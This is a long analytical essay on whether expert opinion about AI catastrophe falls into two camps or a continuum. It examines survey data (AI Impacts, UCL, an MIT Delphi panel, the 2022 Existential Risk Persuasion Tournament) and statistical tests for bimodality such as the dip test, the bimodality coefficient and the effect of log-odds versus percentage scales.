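total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means

An expert's own variance measures how wide that person's range is, and the variance of the means measures how far apart the experts' central forecasts are. A chart with one number per person shows only the variance of the means. If variation split between the two as it did in LEAP, the chart would leave out about half of it.

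Leaving out experts' own uncertainty, which makes up half the variation, makes camps look further apart than they are. In the most divided panel possible, there would be two groups of equal size, and everyone within a group would give the same central forecast. For disagreement to account for only half the variation, each expert's own standard deviation would have to equal the distance from their forecast to the midpoint between the groups. Assuming bell-shaped uncertainty, a member of the low group would then give about a 16% chance that the truth lies on the high group's side of the midpoint. A chart of central forecasts would show two spikes with nothing between them, but the average of everyone's full probability distributions would be one broad hump with a nearly flat top.

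LEAP's figure is an average, so individual questions may divide the panel much more. It also comes from surveys about AI progress and adoption, not catastrophe. The panel has since forecast harms too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gives a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage.

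The same arithmetic works for extinction, though, because a probability already expresses uncertainty about whether the event will happen. If *m* is the group's mean probability and *s* is the standard deviation of its answers, then

share of variation due to disagreement = *s*² / ( *m* (1 − *m*) )

The share of variation that comes from disagreement between experts is zero if everybody gives the same answer, as long as that answer isn't 0% or 100%. It is 100% if one camp is certain of disaster and the other is certain of safety. It is 39% for the 1,321 researchers in the first row of the AI Impacts table and 26% for the 59 safety leaders. So on the percentage scale, most of the variation in both groups comes from individual experts' own uncertainty. The result could be different on log odds.

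### Two groups under one hump

The main objection to the continuum view is that two groups can merge into one flat-topped hump, so a single hump doesn't prove that there is only one group. Men and women differ in average height, for example, but a chart of all adults' heights usually has a single peak. When two bell curves of equal size and width are combined, two peaks appear only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart.

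Expert opinion on AI may well contain hidden groups of this kind. The safety leaders' median is five times the researchers' median, although their answers overlap. If 59 safety leaders were added to a chart of AI Impacts' 2,778 researchers, they would make up 2% of it and nobody would notice them. *Existential risk from AI survey results*, an earlier survey of 44 specialists, provides a smaller example. One reader had correctly predicted that staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation known for its pessimism, would give much higher estimates than the others. Someone who saw the 44 estimates but didn't know where each person worked might have noticed only a long tail.

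The simplest way to look for separate camps is to record more about each respondent and compare the groups. So far, such comparisons haven't found a sharp division. Academics and industry researchers both had a median of 5% on AI Impacts' extinction questions. The median was 10% for people who took their first degree in Asia and 5% for those who studied in North America or Europe. It was 9% for people who had thought a lot about the subject and 5% for those who had thought little about it. In LEAP, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave broadly similar forecasts. But job and region are just easy things to record, and any division may lie elsewhere, for example between people who read different authors or talk to different colleagues.

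Latent class analysis looks for groups using only each person's answers to several questions. If experts form two groups, and people within each group hold roughly the same views apart from random differences, any correlation between two beliefs should largely disappear within each group. If experts instead lie along a continuum of concern, splitting them at the midpoint would leave some correlation in both halves, because the most worried people in each half would still tend to give the more worried answer to every question.

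Some of the data for this test already exist. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* points readers to the full set of anonymised responses, which anybody can analyse. But AI Impacts kept the survey short by giving each person a random selection of questions, so for many pairs of questions only a small part of the sample answered both. A survey designed to find groups would ask everybody the same dozen questions and request ranges as well as single numbers.

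Following the same people over time would also help show whether the tail in 2022 was a new camp. If it was, some of its members should have jumped there from much lower answers, while most other people stayed where they were. If opinion had just spread out, many people would have moved a little. AI Impacts wrote again in 2022 to everyone who had completed its 2016 survey or a similar one from 2019, and LEAP's regular surveys could track changes more closely.

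The two-camp claim is that experts fall into two groups and that few hold views in between. Finding two overlapping groups would confirm only the first part. When two groups overlap so much that their answers form a single hump, many of their members hold views in the middle.

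## The case that there are more than two groups

The two-camp claim and the continuum view both place each expert on a single line from calm to alarmed. The third position is that experts differ on several questions at once: which harms AI will cause, by what route, how soon, and what anyone should do about it. For example, three researchers might be equally alarmed for different reasons. Ana expects AI to put tens of millions of people out of work within five years. Ben thinks a superintelligence may kill everybody around 2060. Chloe fears that a few companies will end up with more power than any government. A chart of p(doom) would capture only Ben's worry, and Ana and Chloe would seem to belong to the calm camp.

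### What worries AI researchers most

Respondents who are asked only for the probability of extinction cannot say that something else worries them more. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism of AI Impacts' 2023 survey in *What are AI researchers worried about?* Their team at University College London (UCL) instead asked people who had posted AI papers online since 2020, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They collected 4,260 usable responses in June and July 2024, and 3,718 of these included an answer to this open question.

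The team first tried software that sorts texts by topic, but found it unhelpful and coded the answers by hand. One researcher drew up 65 categories from a tenth of the answers, and the team revised these to 51. Each answer could fall under up to three categories. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes spending the summer reading the answers as the main coder and accepts that subjective judgement shaped the categories.

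No single worry dominated. The most common were malicious use of AI (10.6%), incorrect or inappropriate use (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job losses (7.1%). Existential risk ranked sixteenth, at 3.4%, or about 126 people.

A topic's rank depends partly on how finely the coders divided it. Worries about how people use AI fill four categories, which together cover nearly 25% of the answers. Worries about powerful AI itself are split among existential risk, alignment and control (4.0% of answers), superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Merging these five categories would give at most 12%, which is still a small minority but could rank first if no other categories were merged.

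The categories also sort answers by the cause of the harm, whatever its size. One researcher feared that AI's carbon footprint would worsen global warming "to the point society fails". That would be a catastrophe by most definitions, but the answer counts as an environmental worry.

Even a perfect count of researchers' top worries would not show how likely they think an existential catastrophe is. People's top worries depend on how soon they expect a harm, how sure they are of it, whether it would affect people they know and whether they think they can do anything about it. Someone who gives human extinction a 5% chance this century may name misinformation as their top worry because they are almost certain that AI is already spreading it. Someone else may name extinction despite giving it only a 1% chance, because nothing else would be as bad.

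Comparing the AI Impacts and UCL surveys suggests that many experts see a substantial chance of catastrophe but worry more about something else. At least 38% of AI Impacts' 2023 respondents put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. If UCL's respondents held similar views, at least a quarter of them would have put the chance that high and still named some other worry. The two results are consistent if people don't always worry most about the worst outcome they consider possible.

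O'Donovan and colleagues also infer that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology rather than a potential superintelligence. Their own data make this doubtful, because about 51% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable and only 24% disagreed, although the survey didn't define the term. Answers to the open-ended question are much better evidence of what researchers consider pressing than of what they consider possible.

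Most respondents (87%) thought that AI's benefits outweigh its risks or that the two balance, while 9% thought that the risks are greater. In a 2023 survey of the British public, the corresponding figures were 57% and 28%. The 87% includes both enthusiasts and people who see large benefits and large risks, so it doesn't show that most AI researchers are unworried about the risks.

### How risk specialists weigh 24 dangers

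Specialists in AI risk also spread their concern widely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 specialists from 37 countries, held in three rounds between September and November 2025. Participants included academics, government policymakers, risk managers from banks and other large companies, and staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, according to the project's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

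The panel considered 24 risks, ranging from discrimination and loss of privacy to AI systems that pursue goals their makers never intended. Members rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as democracy.

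They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new precautions specific to AI, while under "pragmatic mitigations" they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Under business as usual, the panel's mean probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigations, five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%. The table shows five risks for which Saeri and colleagues give both figures or the change between them.

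| Risk | Mean probability of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities, such as deception or designing weapons | 21.5% | 12% |
| People using AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misaligned AI | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

These probabilities are much higher than most answers about extinction, mainly because the threshold is much lower. An AI-assisted cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count. Saeri and colleagues note that earlier forecasting tournaments set the threshold at about 800 million deaths and produced probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030. An expert could agree with both sets of numbers because the thresholds are so different.

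The ranking of the risks changes with the scenario. Competition between developers starts out close to centralisation of power but falls much further once the panel assumes some precautions. Environmental harm stays at 12%, and inequality and unemployment at 11%, both above misaligned AI. Two specialists who agree about how dangerous AI is today may disagree about which dangers will remain, because they expect policy to reduce different risks. A single number for each person combines their view of the danger today with their view of what policy can fix.

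The ranking also depends on whether people care more about typical outcomes or extreme ones. False information was among the panel's five most severe risks by average harm, although its probability of catastrophe was only 12.8%. Misaligned AI had a higher probability of catastrophe but didn't make the top five. This can happen if specialists think that false information will almost certainly do substantial harm, while misaligned AI may do very little or a great deal.

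Saeri and colleagues also asked everyone on the panel to pick the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks were the most common choice, picked by 26.8% of the panel, followed by centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale (22.1%). If members had picked at random, each risk would have received 12.5%, so even the most common choice was picked only about twice as often as expected by chance, and nearly three quarters of the panel left it out.

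The panel's votes support the distinction between worry and expected harm. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth among the top concerns but twentieth in severity. Part of the gap may exist because the whole panel voted on concerns, while only people with relevant expertise rated severity.

Members disagreed most sharply about the probability of catastrophe. Their estimates of average harm clustered around "substantial", a level that covers up to 99 casualties or $100 million in losses. Misaligned AI, dangerous capabilities and centralisation of power were among the more divisive risks. There are no past cases from which to estimate how often these lead to catastrophe, whereas cybercrime has a long record.

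This finding doesn't rule out two camps, because Saeri and colleagues report the panel's average distribution for each risk, and two opposed groups can produce the same average as a panel that agrees. Panelists could choose many different concerns and still split into two groups over the worst outcomes. They could also split differently on each risk, with the people most frightened of misaligned AI fairly calm about unemployment.

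### Positions that don't lie between the camps

Several writers reject the idea of a single scale from calm to alarmed. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that utopian and dystopian visions of AI both treat it as a potential superintelligence acting on its own, and they object to that assumption. When they call AI "normal", they are therefore describing what kind of thing it is rather than how much change it will bring.

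Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi make a similar argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026). They trace today's debate to the science fiction of the 1990s, in which machines become superintelligent and either wipe out humanity or make people into gods with superhuman servants. They call it a "scandal" that this dream still shapes the discussion. Someone who shares their view would presumably put the probability that superintelligence will kill everyone near zero. An enthusiast who expects superintelligence soon and trusts it completely might give the same number.

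Kapoor and colleagues, in their November 2026 essay on the "missing quadrant", replace the line with a two-axis chart. The vertical axis shows how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society. The horizontal axis shows how seriously they take the "bottlenecks" that slow its effects, such as regulation, professional habits and the inertia of large organisations. People in the top left expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks. People in the bottom right treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them. They announce a research organisation, STABL, for the top right, where people take both AI's potential and the bottlenecks seriously.

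Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Someone in the top left says that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease. Someone in the bottom right replies that new drugs still have to pass clinical trials, which take years, and often stops there. Kapoor and colleagues agree about the trials and ask how to make them faster without making them less safe. They approach risk the same way. They see aligning AI as one defence among many, and they want more work on resilience, society's ability to withstand harm when other defences fail.

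Their chart explains a puzzle in the UCL survey. Researchers who thought AGI inevitable were more likely than those who didn't to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% versus 1%), and much more likely to agree that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. These tendencies point in opposite directions on a scale from calm to alarmed. On the chart, both fit people who take AI's potential seriously, some of whom fear it while others want to develop it quickly. However, only 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable named these risks first, so we can infer little about most of them from this pattern.

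The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh separates the size of a catastrophe from the route to it, two things that p(doom) combines. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a "decisive" route, in which an uncontrollable superintelligence or something like it causes a sudden disaster, with an "accumulative" one. On the accumulative route, smaller harms such as manipulation, security failures and economic disruption build up and reinforce one another. They weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes irreversible collapse.

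Somebody who accepts Kasirzadeh's account can worry mainly about misinformation because they fear it will lead to an existential catastrophe. UCL's coders would have classified that person's answer as misinformation unless it mentioned the possible catastrophe. A respondent who takes "existential risk" to mean a robot takeover might also give it a low probability, even if they think civilisation could quite possibly collapse. However, the account is a theory of how catastrophe could happen and doesn't show that many experts expect it to happen that way. It also depends on the harms reinforcing one another faster than people can repair the damage, and societies often recover from several troubles at once.

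Kasirzadeh's view combines two sets of concerns that the other authors tend to keep separate. A supporter would agree with AI safety researchers that extinction or permanent collapse is a serious possibility, and with critics of AI companies that today's harms deserve attention now. Supporters may be as alarmed as anyone in the debate, so it would be misleading to call their position "moderate".

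### Separate groups or one wide cloud?

Experts form several groups only if many of them share particular combinations of views and few hold the combinations in between. Evidence that opinion has several dimensions isn't enough to show this.

There is a simple test for whether one dimension is enough. If a shared level of concern is all that links people's answers, then any four statements A, B, C and D should satisfy

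correlation(A, B) × correlation(C, D) = correlation(A, C) × correlation(B, D)

because both sides equal the product of the four statements' correlations with concern. If real answers depart from this by more than chance would explain, one level of concern isn't enough. Field's network diagram can't settle the matter, because it leaves out the weak correlations, which the test needs too.

The clearest evidence for a second dimension comes from a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarise. Respondents rated how likely AI was to bring various benefits and harms, and their ratings of the harms accounted for less than 1% of the variation in their ratings of the benefits. If opinion lay on one line from optimism to pessimism, the two would be more closely related, because scientists who thought the benefits likely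 would tend to think the harms unlikely.

Bao and colleagues then used latent profile analysis, a relative of latent class analysis for numerical ratings, to divide the scientists into five groups:

| Group | Expected harms | Expected benefits | Share of scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | High | High | 40.9% |
| Ambiguous | Medium | Medium | 28.8% |
| Positive | Low | High | 20.6% |
| Sceptical | High | Low | 9.5% |
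| Indifferent | Low | Low | 0.2% |

The positive and sceptical groups fit easily into the two-camp picture, but together they make up only 30% of the sample. The largest group expects AI to do a great deal of both good and harm, a view that a single scale from optimist to pessimist can't represent.

The evidence for five distinct groups seems weaker. They correspond to the four corners and the centre of a square, which is also how someone might divide a single cloud of points for convenience. More than a quarter of the scientists are in the centre, where separate groups would leave a gap. The group sizes also depend on the method. Sorting the same survey's ratings into three broad bands before looking for groups puts about a fifth of the scientists in the sceptical group instead of a tenth, although the ambivalent group stays at about 41%. The questionnaire covered harms such as inequality,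 lost jobs and threats to personal liberty, so the results don't show how these scientists would divide over extinction.

Researchers can look for groups through co-authorship, without asking anybody's opinion. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They distinguish AI safety research, which focuses on controlling AI systems and existential risk, from AI ethics research, which focuses on fairness, accountability and harm to people now. They selected and labelled papers by keywords, used a language model to check that each was relevant, and then traced who wrote with whom.

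About 83% of co-authorship ties were within one field. If the authors who published only on safety and those who published only on ethics had chosen co-authors at random, about half of the ties would have been within one field. Only 5% of papers supplied more than 85% of the links between the fields. Roytburg and Miller used co-authorship rather than citations because people may cite a paper to attack it, while writing a paper together takes cooperation.

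The 83% figure makes the division look tidier than it is. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had used keywords from both fields. Roytburg and Miller must have either left these people out of the 83% calculation or assigned each of them to one side, because the published figures match a calculation with only two groups. Safety researchers had 73.5% of their ties within safety, and ethics researchers had 68.2% of theirs within ethics. For every 100 ties between the fields, that makes about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics. Ties within a field are therefore 491 out of 591, or 83.1%, which is exactly the overall figure. But one keyword from the other field was enough to count an author as mixed, so 51% probably overstates how many really work on both.

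Even if the gap between safety and ethics researchers is as wide as it looks, it isn't the divide that the two-camp claim describes. Both groups think that companies are developing AI with too little restraint, but they disagree about which harms deserve attention. Many on the ethics side argue that talk of extinction takes money and talent away from helping people whom AI is already hurting. Some on the safety side reply that demands for justice are hard to turn into instructions for engineers. A researcher who thought both sets of fears exaggerated would belong to neither field. Roytburg and Miller couldn't have found a group of such researchers, because they collected only safety and ethics papers and scored each one on a scale between the two fields.

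People usually write papers with colleagues who study the same subject, so a gap in co-authorship between safety and ethics researchers doesn't show that they disagree. Specialists in computer vision and in translation would probably look just as separate, and nobody would conclude that they hold rival worldviews. Showing that safety and ethics researchers form two groups of opinion would require asking both groups the same questions about present and future harms, and checking whether researchers who work on both subjects give answers in between.

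The "missing quadrant" chart has a similar gap in its evidence. Kapoor and colleagues don't count how many experts belong in each quadrant, though they say few people work in the top right. If nearly everyone else is in the top left or the bottom right, then someone's view of AI's potential is enough to predict their view of the bottlenecks. In that case the two axes amount to one, and the chart still describes two camps, only divided in a different place.

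The Delphi data, which Saeri and colleagues have made public, could provide a better test. Each member picked a top three from 24 risks, so the data show how often any two risks were picked together. If there are distinct groups, some pairs should appear far more often than the popularity of the individual risks would predict. For instance, members who picked dangerous capabilities might often pick weapons too, and rarely inequality. If members share one broad set of concerns and differ only in emphasis, most pairs should appear about as often as chance predicts.

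## Whether the two peaks depend on the scale used

A chart of expert opinion can have one peak when the horizontal axis is in percentages and two when it is in log odds, or the reverse. Most of the results described so far are in percentages, which put 0.001% and 1% at almost the same point. Percentages could therefore hide a split among the sceptics, or show a split that disappears on another scale. Anyone who reports two peaks needs to say which scale they used and how they looked for the peaks.

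### Four ways to look for a second peak

The simplest method is a histogram. You divide the scale into bands, count the answers in each and look for two peaks with a dip between them. Wide bands can merge two peaks, while narrow ones can split a single peak into several by chance. Experts also tend to answer 1, 5, 10 or 50%, a pattern called heaping, which produces a spike at each of those numbers when the bands are narrow.

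The dip test replaces the eye with a calculation. Hartigan and Hartigan (1985), in *The Dip Test of Unimodality*, start from the cumulative curve *F*, which gives the share of people who answered at or below each value. If the answers have one peak, this curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. The dip *D* measures how far the real curve is from the closest curve *G* of that shape:

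*D* = the smallest value, over all one-peaked curves *G*, of the largest gap between *F*(*x*) and *G*(*x*)

Random samples always have some dip, so researchers next draw many samples of the same size from a flat distribution, in which every value is equally likely. If fewer than 5% of these samples have a dip as large as the real data's, researchers usually reject the idea of a single peak. Hartigan and Hartigan chose the flat distribution because, in large samples, it's the hardest one-peaked shape to tell from a two-peaked one.

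*Dip Test Distributions, P-values, and other Explorations*, a guide to software for the test, includes a sample of 63 values with a dip of 0.0595. About 8.7% of samples that size drawn from a flat distribution would have a dip at least as large, so the evidence against a single peak is weak. In a sample ten times as large, the same dip would almost never occur by chance. Di Martino, Cinelli and Cerqueti (2025) criticise the test because its results are hard to compare between samples of different sizes, and because in a very large sample it rejects a single peak over trivial irregularities.

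Heaping, the clustering of answers on round numbers, is a serious problem for the dip test in surveys about AI risk. The cumulative curve of a one-peaked distribution can jump only at the peak. If a tenth of respondents answer exactly 10% and the peak is somewhere else, the dip must be at least 0.05, whatever the other answers are. With 1,321 respondents, as in AI Impacts' largest extinction question, fewer than one in ten samples from a uniform distribution would have a dip above about 0.013. The test would therefore reject a single peak simply because people favor round numbers. A fairer comparison would use simulated one-peaked samples, rounded the way people round their answers.

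The bimodality coefficient is easier to compute. It needs only the number of answers *n*, their skewness *m*₃, which measures how lopsided they are, and their excess kurtosis *m*₄, which measures how heavy their tails are compared with a bell curve's. Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues (2013), in *Good things peak in pairs*, give the formula:

BC = ( *m*₃² + 1 ) / ( *m*₄ + 3(*n* − 1)² / ((*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)) )

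In a large sample, the bimodality coefficient is 1/3 for a bell curve, 5/9 (about 0.556) for a flat distribution, and 1 for two equal spikes. Researchers take values above 5/9 as a sign of two peaks. No formula exists for how much the coefficient varies by chance, so it can't be used for a proper significance test.

The formula's numerator includes the square of skewness, so a lopsided distribution with one peak can easily score above 5/9. Pfister and colleagues illustrate this with two invented samples of 100 values. One has a single peak and a long tail, and the other is similar but has a clear second peak in the tail. The one-peaked sample scores higher because the second peak makes the other sample less lopsided.

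The coefficient can also miss a second hump. Of the two panels invented earlier to match Severin Field's results, the one with a single hump scores 0.47 and the one with a visible dip in the middle scores 0.53, both below the threshold.

A fourth method compares two models. One assumes that the answers come from a single bell curve, and the other that they come from a mixture of two. The mixture always fits at least as well, because it has five adjustable numbers (two means, two standard deviations and the share of people in each group) while the single curve has two. Akaike's information criterion, or AIC, therefore charges each model for its adjustable numbers:

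AIC = 2 × (adjustable numbers) − 2 × (log of the likelihood of the data)

The model with the lower AIC is preferred. But if it has two curves, the second may only be fitting a long tail or a cluster of answers at 50%. Even if the second curve describes a real group, the two groups may overlap so much that their combined answers have one peak.

### How the tests compare

Freeman and Dale (2012), in *Assessing bimodality to detect the presence of a dual cognitive process*, tested three of these methods on 17,600 computer-generated samples of between 250 and 2,000 values. Some samples had one group. Others had a second group, which contained 5% to 50% of the values and was one to eight standard deviations from the first. Freeman and Dale also made many of the samples lopsided, because reaction times and similar measurements usually are.

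| Method | One-group samples wrongly classed as two-peaked | Two-group samples classed as two-peaked |
|---|---|---|
| Dip test | 0% | 58% or 65% |
| Bimodality coefficient | 14% or 21% | about 65% |
| Mixture comparison (AIC) | 81% | about 95% |

(Where there are two figures, the paper's text and its summary table disagree.)

The mixture comparison found two groups in almost every sample, including 81% of those that had only one. Freeman and Dale had skewed a similar share of the one-group samples, four fifths, so skew probably caused most of the errors. This makes the method a poor choice for extinction probabilities given as percentages, which are skewed because most answers are low and a few are very high.

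The dip test performs best, and some of its recorded misses were not errors. Freeman and Dale counted every two-group sample as two-peaked, even when the groups were one standard deviation apart, but two equal bell curves that close together form a single hump. However, the test's perfect record on one-group samples comes from smooth computer-generated numbers without heaping.

The dip test is also weak at finding a small second group. In samples of 2,000 without skew, it detected two equal groups when they were about three standard deviations apart, but a group with 10% of the values had to be about five standard deviations away to be detected. If a tenth of experts formed a distinct camp of pessimists, the test could easily miss them.

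All four methods require choosing a scale because they depend on the distances between people's estimates. Converting percentages to log odds changes those distances, even though it keeps the estimates in the same order.

### One peak in log odds, two in percentages

Suppose the natural log of the odds given by a large group of experts follows a bell curve with a mean of −2.5 and a standard deviation of 5. The median answer is then 7.6%. Each unit on the log scale multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so an expert one standard deviation above the mean gives odds about 150 times as high as the median expert's.

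Now suppose that a poll offers these experts four possible answers:

| Answer | Share of experts | Range in log odds | Share per percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 34% | below −4.6 | 34 |
| 1% to 10% | 19% | −4.6 to −2.2 | 2.1 |
| 10% to 50% | 17% | −2.2 to 0 | 0.4 |
| Above 50% | 31% | above 0 | 0.6 |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

The experts' estimates have only one peak in log odds, but they look like two camps when drawn as four bars of equal width. A third of the experts dismiss the danger, nearly a third think disaster more likely than not, and fewer fall in each of the two bands between. Those middle bands hold fewer people because they are narrow. Together they cover 4.6 units of log odds, less than one standard deviation, while the two outer bands extend without limit. The middle bands are the most crowded part of the log odds scale, with nearly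 8% of the experts per unit.

It's tempting to conclude that the uneven bands created the two camps. That would be wrong, because ten equal bands on the percentage scale show two peaks as well:

| Answer (%) | 0–10 | 10–20 | 20–30 | 30–40 | 40–50 | 50–60 | 60–70 | 70–80 | 80–90 | 90–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of experts (%) | 52.4 | 6.4 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 17.4 |

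The share falls to a low point between 50% and 60% and then rises again, so the second peak is real on this scale. It comes from the way the two scales stretch against each other. If *p* is the probability as a fraction, then

density on the probability scale = density in log odds / ( *p*(1 − *p*) )

One percentage point covers 0.04 units of log odds around 50%, but about one unit, or 25 times as much, around 1% or 99%. A band near either end of the percentage scale therefore includes people from a much longer stretch of log odds than an equally wide band in the middle. The bell curve thins out towards its tails, but this one is so wide that the stretching has a larger effect over most of the scale.

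If the bell curve is centred at 50%, two peaks appear in percentages once its standard deviation exceeds √2, or about 1.4 natural units, which means a typical expert's odds differ from the central odds by a factor of four. With the centre at −2.5, as in this example, the standard deviation has to exceed about 2.4, a factor of 11. So two peaks in percentages may mean only that experts differ by large factors around one central view.

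A split can also show up in log odds and disappear in percentages. Suppose half a panel puts the chance of extinction at around one in a million and the other half puts it at around 1%. In log odds, the two groups are far apart. In percentages, both are near the bottom of the scale, and a histogram with ten-point bands shows one bar. Someone looking for the camps in the public debate might not care about this split, since neither half expects a catastrophe. But the two halves disagree by a factor of 10,000, and they presumably have different reasons for their answers.

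### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is a good real example because participants could give very small probabilities and the raw forecasts are public. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Some summaries swap these two figures. The experts included 32 specialists in AI, 15 in existential risk generally, 12 in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk and 9 in climate.

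In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Luisa Rodriguez interviews Ezra Karger, the tournament's lead researcher, about its design. Every participant had to forecast the chance that AI, nuclear war and other causes would lead to human extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100, as well as a random selection of 45 shorter-run questions. Karger's team spent about six months on definitions, because earlier estimates of "AI risk" had covered everything from annoyance to extinction.

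The forecasting had four stages:

1. Each participant forecast alone, without seeing anybody else's answers.
2. Participants joined teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged these into mixed teams, which discussed the questions and revised again.
4. Each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could make a last revision.

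At every stage, participants explained their forecasts in writing, and the organisers gave prizes for good explanations. Rewarding accuracy was harder. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe forecasting tournaments as badly suited to existential risks, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and few short-run outcomes are good stand-ins for the ones that matter. For long-run questions, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for correctly predicting other groups' forecasts. This encourages careful thought but can't show which group is right about extinction.

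Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI over the long run, and that months of discussion did little to change either group's views. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%.

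Whether the two groups disagree more about the near future or the distant future depends on the scale:

| AI causes human extinction by | Superforecasters' median | AI experts' median | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log odds (base ten) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 0.02 | 2.3 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 2.6 | 0.9 |

Between the first row and the last, the gap grows more than a hundredfold in percentage points but shrinks by more than half in log odds. Both columns are correct. The two groups' forecasts imply a bigger difference in expected deaths by 2100 than by 2030, but the odds they would accept on a bet are further apart for 2030.

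The gap does not seem to arise simply because experts give higher probabilities in general. Experts and superforecasters gave almost identical medians, about 0.004%, for extinction from natural causes such as asteroid impacts. The two groups can agree on a very small probability when there is a long record to estimate it from.

### The spread within each group

The medians hide much larger differences within each group. An independent writer plotted the raw forecasts on a base-ten logarithmic scale. Among the 88 superforecasters who answered the question about AI and extinction by 2100, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. At least a tenth of them gave a probability below one in five million. On a percentage chart, half of the superforecasters' estimates fall within the bottom 0.38 of a percentage point, where the differences between them are invisible.

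The 29 AI experts who answered were less scattered. Two gave estimates far below the others, which were spread fairly evenly on the logarithmic scale from 0.1% to near certainty. The specialists in existential risk generally were closer together still, differing by a factor of ten or a hundred. For extinction by 2030, though, the AI experts' answers spanned about ten orders of magnitude.

If AI experts' answers were spread evenly on this logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 100%, a third would fall between 0.1% and 1%, a third between 1% and 10%, and a third above 10%. The median would be 3.2%, very close to the real one. In percentages, two thirds of the answers would be below 10%, one in ten would be between 10% and 20%, and the share in each higher ten-point band would keep falling, to 1.5% in the top band. In log odds, the distribution would be nearly flat at first and then decline. There would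 be no dip between two camps on any of the three scales.

The bimodality coefficient can also be badly misleading for answers with this shape. On the logarithmic scale, a perfectly even spread scores 5/9, exactly on the threshold. Converted to percentages, the same answers score 0.80 entirely because of skew, though researchers would normally read that score as strong evidence of two peaks.

Nobody seems to have published a formal test for two peaks in these forecasts. A dip test would be easy to run on the public data, but it would reveal little about the AI experts because there are only 29 of them. In a sample that small, chance alone produces a dip of about 0.09 nearly one time in ten. If the middle third of the experts' range, from 1% to 10%, were empty and the experts were split equally between the two sides, the dip would still be only about 0.125. The test might detect a gap that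 wide, but it would probably miss a middle that just had fewer forecasts than either side. The superforecasters are a better sample for the test, though their lowest answers raise a different problem.

### What to do with an answer of zero

Some participants answered exactly 0%, which cannot be shown on a logarithmic scale because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The independent analysis plotted these answers at one in a quadrillion so that they would appear on the chart, and left them out when calculating standard deviations. Leaving out zeros removes the most sceptical people, and replacing them with a tiny number creates a cluster at a point that the analyst picked.

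In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, a quarter of respondents gave a 0% chance of an extremely bad outcome. If an analyst records those zeros as 0.5%, they have base-ten log odds of −2.3, close to the answers of people who said 1%. If the analyst records them as one in a quadrillion, their log odds are −15, and they form a separate peak far from everyone else. An analyst could therefore produce or remove a camp of sceptics by changing the value substituted for zero.

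AI Impacts asked respondents to divide 100% among five outcomes, which encourages whole numbers, so many of the zeros probably mean "less than 1%". Others may literally mean zero. One participant in the 2022 tournament recalled a teammate who thought that human extinction could not happen unless God decided to end the world, and evidence about AI would not change an answer based on that belief. Surveys could distinguish the two kinds of zero by following up each one with a choice between "impossible" and several ranges of small odds.

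For existing data, it is safest to record a zero as "below the smallest answer that people were likely to give" and check whether the conclusion holds when the zeros are placed at different values below that point. A second peak that appears only when the zeros are placed at one in a quadrillion isn't evidence of a second camp.

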